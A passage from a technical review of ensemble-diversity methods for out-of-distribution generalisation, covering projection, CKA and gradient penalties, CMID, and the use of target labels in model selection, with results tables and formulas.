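Yunis tested the projection method in a smaller version of this experiment. Each ensemble consisted of ten ResNet-18 networks trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, using only ten of the 1,000 classes to save time. A linear classifier then used the ensemble's features to classify CIFAR-100 images. The comparison included a single network four times as wide, which had 181 million parameters, while each ordinary ResNet-18 had 11 million.

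| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 0.251 ± 0.006 |
| Ten networks with different random seeds | 0.298 ± 0.004 |
| Ten networks with projection | 0.304 ± 0.003 |
| Ten networks with a penalty on similar representations | 0.357 ± 0.003 |

Projection gained only 0.6 points over random seeds. Yunis's explanation is that orthogonal weights don't necessarily capture different features. For example, a weight vector with one entry of 1 and 100 entries of 0.1 is orthogonal to the same vector with each 0.1 changed to −0.1, because their dot product is $1-100\times0.01=0$. Yet both vectors give by far the most weight to the same input.

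A network can also move a feature to a different hidden unit. If the first network computes the digit in unit 1 and the next layer reads it with weights $(1,0)$, a second network can compute the digit in unit 2 and read it with $(0,1)$. These weights are orthogonal, but the two networks compute the same function. This does not work in the first layer, whose inputs are fixed pixels. That may be why projection worked in the small network, where the first layer sees the digit and the photograph in separate places. A ResNet's first layer instead applies the same small filters everywhere in the image.

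### Penalising similar representations

The replacement method compares how two networks represent the same images, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' representations of a batch, with every column centred. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between every pair of images according to the first network, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA is 1 when the two matrices are proportional. Moving a feature to another hidden unit leaves it unchanged. (The thesis prints $XY^\top$ in the numerator, which would not have this property, but its description matches the standard formula above.)

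When CKA is computed on one image from each Waterbirds group, two networks that represent only the bird have a CKA of 1, even if different hidden units hold the feature, and either network has a CKA of 0 with one that represents only the background. By CKA, the members of the projection ensemble were about as similar to each other as networks with different random seeds, which supports the explanation for the failure.

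Yunis therefore used CKA as a penalty. The first network trains normally. While network $i$ trains, each batch also passes through one randomly chosen earlier network $j$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}+\gamma\,\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\mathrm{CKA}\big(X_l^i,X_l^j\big),$$

where the sum runs over $N$ chosen layers. Comparing with one earlier network at a time saves memory.

The penalty raised accuracy from 0.298 to 0.357. Both ensembles have the same number of networks and features, and the gain is far larger than the variation between the five runs. But training on ten classes leaves unusually many useful features undiscovered. Zhang and Bottou's networks, which were trained on all of ImageNet, were each 73% accurate on CIFAR-100, and it is unknown whether the penalty would improve an ensemble of such networks.

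The experiment also contains no known spurious feature, so it tests whether features transfer to new classes rather than whether a network can avoid a shortcut. The penalty may be less suited to avoiding shortcuts, because it compares representations only on source images. In the Waterbirds training set, bird and background have a correlation of 0.87, so one bird feature and one background feature have a CKA of $0.87^2\approx0.76$. If the correlation were perfect, their CKA would be 1, and replacing one with the other would not reduce the penalty. Real representations also contain details that vary within a class, such as the bird's posture, and the penalty could make the representations differ in these details. Yunis reports no results for the CKA penalty on MNIST-CIFAR.

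### The failure in language models

Yunis next trained small language models on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The two datasets use similar words but cover different topics. A language model predicts the next token directly, so this test needs no new classifier. The ensemble averaged the predictions of six models.

As with images, a random ensemble did better on the shifted data than a single wider model, though it did slightly worse on the stories. Adding the CKA penalty did not improve on the random ensemble. Cross-entropy (lower is better) was 7.69 ± 0.03 with the penalty and 7.68 ± 0.02 for the random ensemble. Four variants of the penalty scored between 7.69 and 7.72: penalising only the most similar pair of layers, averaging the representations over each sequence, comparing individual tokens, and first projecting the representations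 onto random directions.

The proposed explanation is that the models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted. With only ten image classes, a network has plenty of spare capacity to represent the images differently. Language modelling uses much more of a network's capacity, since the training error can never reach zero. Yunis checked this by measuring the CKA between the gradients of the prediction loss at each layer. The penalty made the representations less similar in both the image networks and the language models, but it made the gradients less similar only in the image networks.

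Three further methods worked with the models' outputs:

- **Negative correlation learning** rewards each model for predictions that differ from the ensemble's.
- **Error weighting** multiplies the loss on each token by $1+\gamma(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an earlier model gave to the correct token.
- **Entropy weighting** gives more weight to tokens about which an earlier model was uncertain.

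Their best scores were 7.66, 7.65 and 7.65. The differences from 7.68 are too small to mean much, since the thesis lists the score of the evenly averaged entropy-weighted ensemble as 7.65 in one table and 7.68 in another.

The conflict between accuracy and disagreement may partly explain this result, since accurate models rarely disagree on source data. The models also did poorly on the target task. Their cross-entropy of 7.68, if it uses natural logarithms, is equivalent to guessing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens. Unfamiliar vocabulary may have hidden any benefit from more diverse features.

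### Comparing gradients instead of outputs

Teney and colleagues avoid some of this conflict by comparing input gradients, which describe how a prediction would change if the input changed. Two networks can give the same output for every source image and still have different gradients. For classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ with input $h$, the penalty is

$$\delta(h)=\nabla_hg_1^\star(h)\cdot\nabla_hg_2^\star(h),$$

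where $g^\star$ is the score of the classifier's top class. Training adds this up over all pairs of classifiers and all source examples. If one classifier responds only to the digit and another only to the photograph, their gradients are orthogonal and the penalty is zero, even if the two features are completely correlated in the source data.

They tested it on four-image collages like those Lee and colleagues used for DivDis, with small fully connected networks as classifiers. The table gives the best network's accuracy, in per cent, for each collection when only one of the images determines the label.

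| Collection | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, no penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 networks, gradient penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 96 networks, gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Without the penalty, all 32 networks used the digit. With it, each of the other images was learned by some networks, including the photograph, on which the best of four DivDis heads reached only 53.4%. This is the strongest evidence that source data alone can be enough to find several completely correlated features. But the four images are in separate places, which makes orthogonal gradients easy to achieve. On Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background overlap, the version that Lee and colleagues tested did no better than an ordinary ensemble.

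Training networks to have orthogonal gradients can also split a single feature between them. For example, one network might use the left side of a digit and another the right. Teney and colleagues warn that with too many networks, each could learn a different part of a robust solution, while with too few, the same network could mix robust and spurious features.

This method does not need a pretrained network, although Yunis classes it with those that do. The collage networks learned directly from pixels. The experiments on natural images, however, fitted small classifiers to the features of a larger network. On BAR, a dataset that tests whether a network can recognise activities in unfamiliar places, the penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers from 64.9% to 67.1%. Two existing regularisers reached 67.0% without comparing classifiers. On PACS, which contains four styles of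 image, the penalty raised the best classifier's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%.

### Penalising dependence on a simple model

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, train only two models. The first, $M_s$, is too simple to learn much beyond the spurious feature. The second, $M$, minimises

$$\mathcal L(M)+\lambda\,I(M;M_s\mid Y),$$

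where $I(M;M_s\mid Y)$ is the mutual information between the two models' predictions within each class. They call the method CMID. Conditioning on the class is necessary because two accurate models both depend on the label, and ordinary mutual information would penalise them for being right.

In the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of each kind of bird has the unusual background. If both models use only the background, the penalty is about 0.20. If the second model always recognises the bird, its prediction is constant within each class and the penalty is zero. To make the penalty differentiable, the method replaces definite predictions with a smooth function of the predicted probabilities. This also distinguishes confident predictions from uncertain ones when neither model makes mistakes. In a synthetic dataset with two perfectly predictive features, CMID learned to use both, whereas JTT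 had no errors to upweight.

CMID assumes that the spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one. On Waterbirds, a shallow network distinguished the backgrounds with 78.4% accuracy but the birds with only 60.4%. A linear model was too weak to learn the backgrounds, and a ResNet learned some of the bird features too, so CMID worked best with the shallow network. CMID's theoretical guarantee also assumes that all the invariant features are complex. If the simple feature is the invariant one, the penalty discourages the model from using it, as it would in the version of the coloured digits where colour is invariant.

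The table gives accuracy in per cent on four benchmarks.

| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | JTT | CMID | Average: ERM → CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 97.3 → 88.6 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 75.3 | 95.6 → 84.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 82.4 → 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 74.8 | 92.6 → 84.2 |

CMID did better than JTT only on CivilComments. Vasudeva and colleagues say it is not very effective on CelebA, where a simple model predicts hair colour (84.3%) almost as well as gender (88.3%). Even so, CMID's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 28 points higher than ERM's.

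Model selection may explain much of that gain. CMID's hyperparameters were chosen on validation data with group labels, and the plain ERM networks that Idrissi and colleagues tuned on such data scored slightly higher than CMID on both CelebA and Waterbirds. The evidence for the penalty itself is stronger on MultiNLI, where CMID scored about four points higher than tuned ERM.

### Labels in the final step

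None of these methods needs target data or group labels in the loss that trains its networks, but most of their published results use one or the other to obtain the final predictor.

| Experiment | How the final predictor is obtained | Shifted data or group labels in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on MNIST-CIFAR (Yunis) | No network is chosen | None |
| Image ensembles (Yunis) | A linear classifier combines all the features | Labelled CIFAR-100 images |
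| Language models (Yunis) | The ensemble averages its predictions | None |
| ImageNet ensembles (Zhang and Bottou) | A linear classifier combines all the features | Labelled images from each new task |
| Gradient penalty (Teney and colleagues) | The best network in the collection | Labelled test data from the shifted distribution |
| CMID on the four benchmarks (Vasudeva and colleagues) | Model selection on validation data | Group labels, and balanced backgrounds on Waterbirds |

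The linear classifiers need far more target labels than DivDis does, since CIFAR-100 has 50,000 labelled training images. Some labels are unavoidable because the classes are new, and training a linear classifier is a reasonable way to test whether useful features exist. But the test provides the same kind of help as last-layer retraining, which Yunis objects to.

Target labels may have influenced the training of the image ensembles too. Yunis tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1,000 and several choices of layers, then reported the best setting without naming the data used to choose it. If Yunis chose it by accuracy on CIFAR-100, the 0.357 is somewhat optimistic, because the random ensemble had no such settings to tune. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain a gain of 5.9 points, though. In language modelling, choosing the best setting would also have favoured the penalties, which makes their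 failure there more convincing.

Teney and colleagues state that their method only postpones the need for extra information until model selection. Their main scores assume an ideal choice of network. On PACS, a randomly chosen network from the collection scored 82.9% with the penalty and 82.0% without it, so most of the improvement to 84.2% depends on choosing well. The network that did best on art paintings in PACS also detected horses and people better in a separate dataset, with an AUC of 79.7% compared with 74.6% for the best network trained without the penalty.

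Yunis tried to replace the final choice with a rule only for the language-model ensembles, which make predictions without any target labels. The rules weighted each model on each token by the model's uncertainty or by how far its prediction was from the ensemble's. None improved on a simple average. Yunis suspects that such rules cannot distinguish a correct unusual prediction from a mistake, and suggests fitting the weights on held-out data. Weights fitted on data from the source distribution would favour the models that predict stories best, so finding the best weights for Wikipedia would probably require text from Wikipedia.
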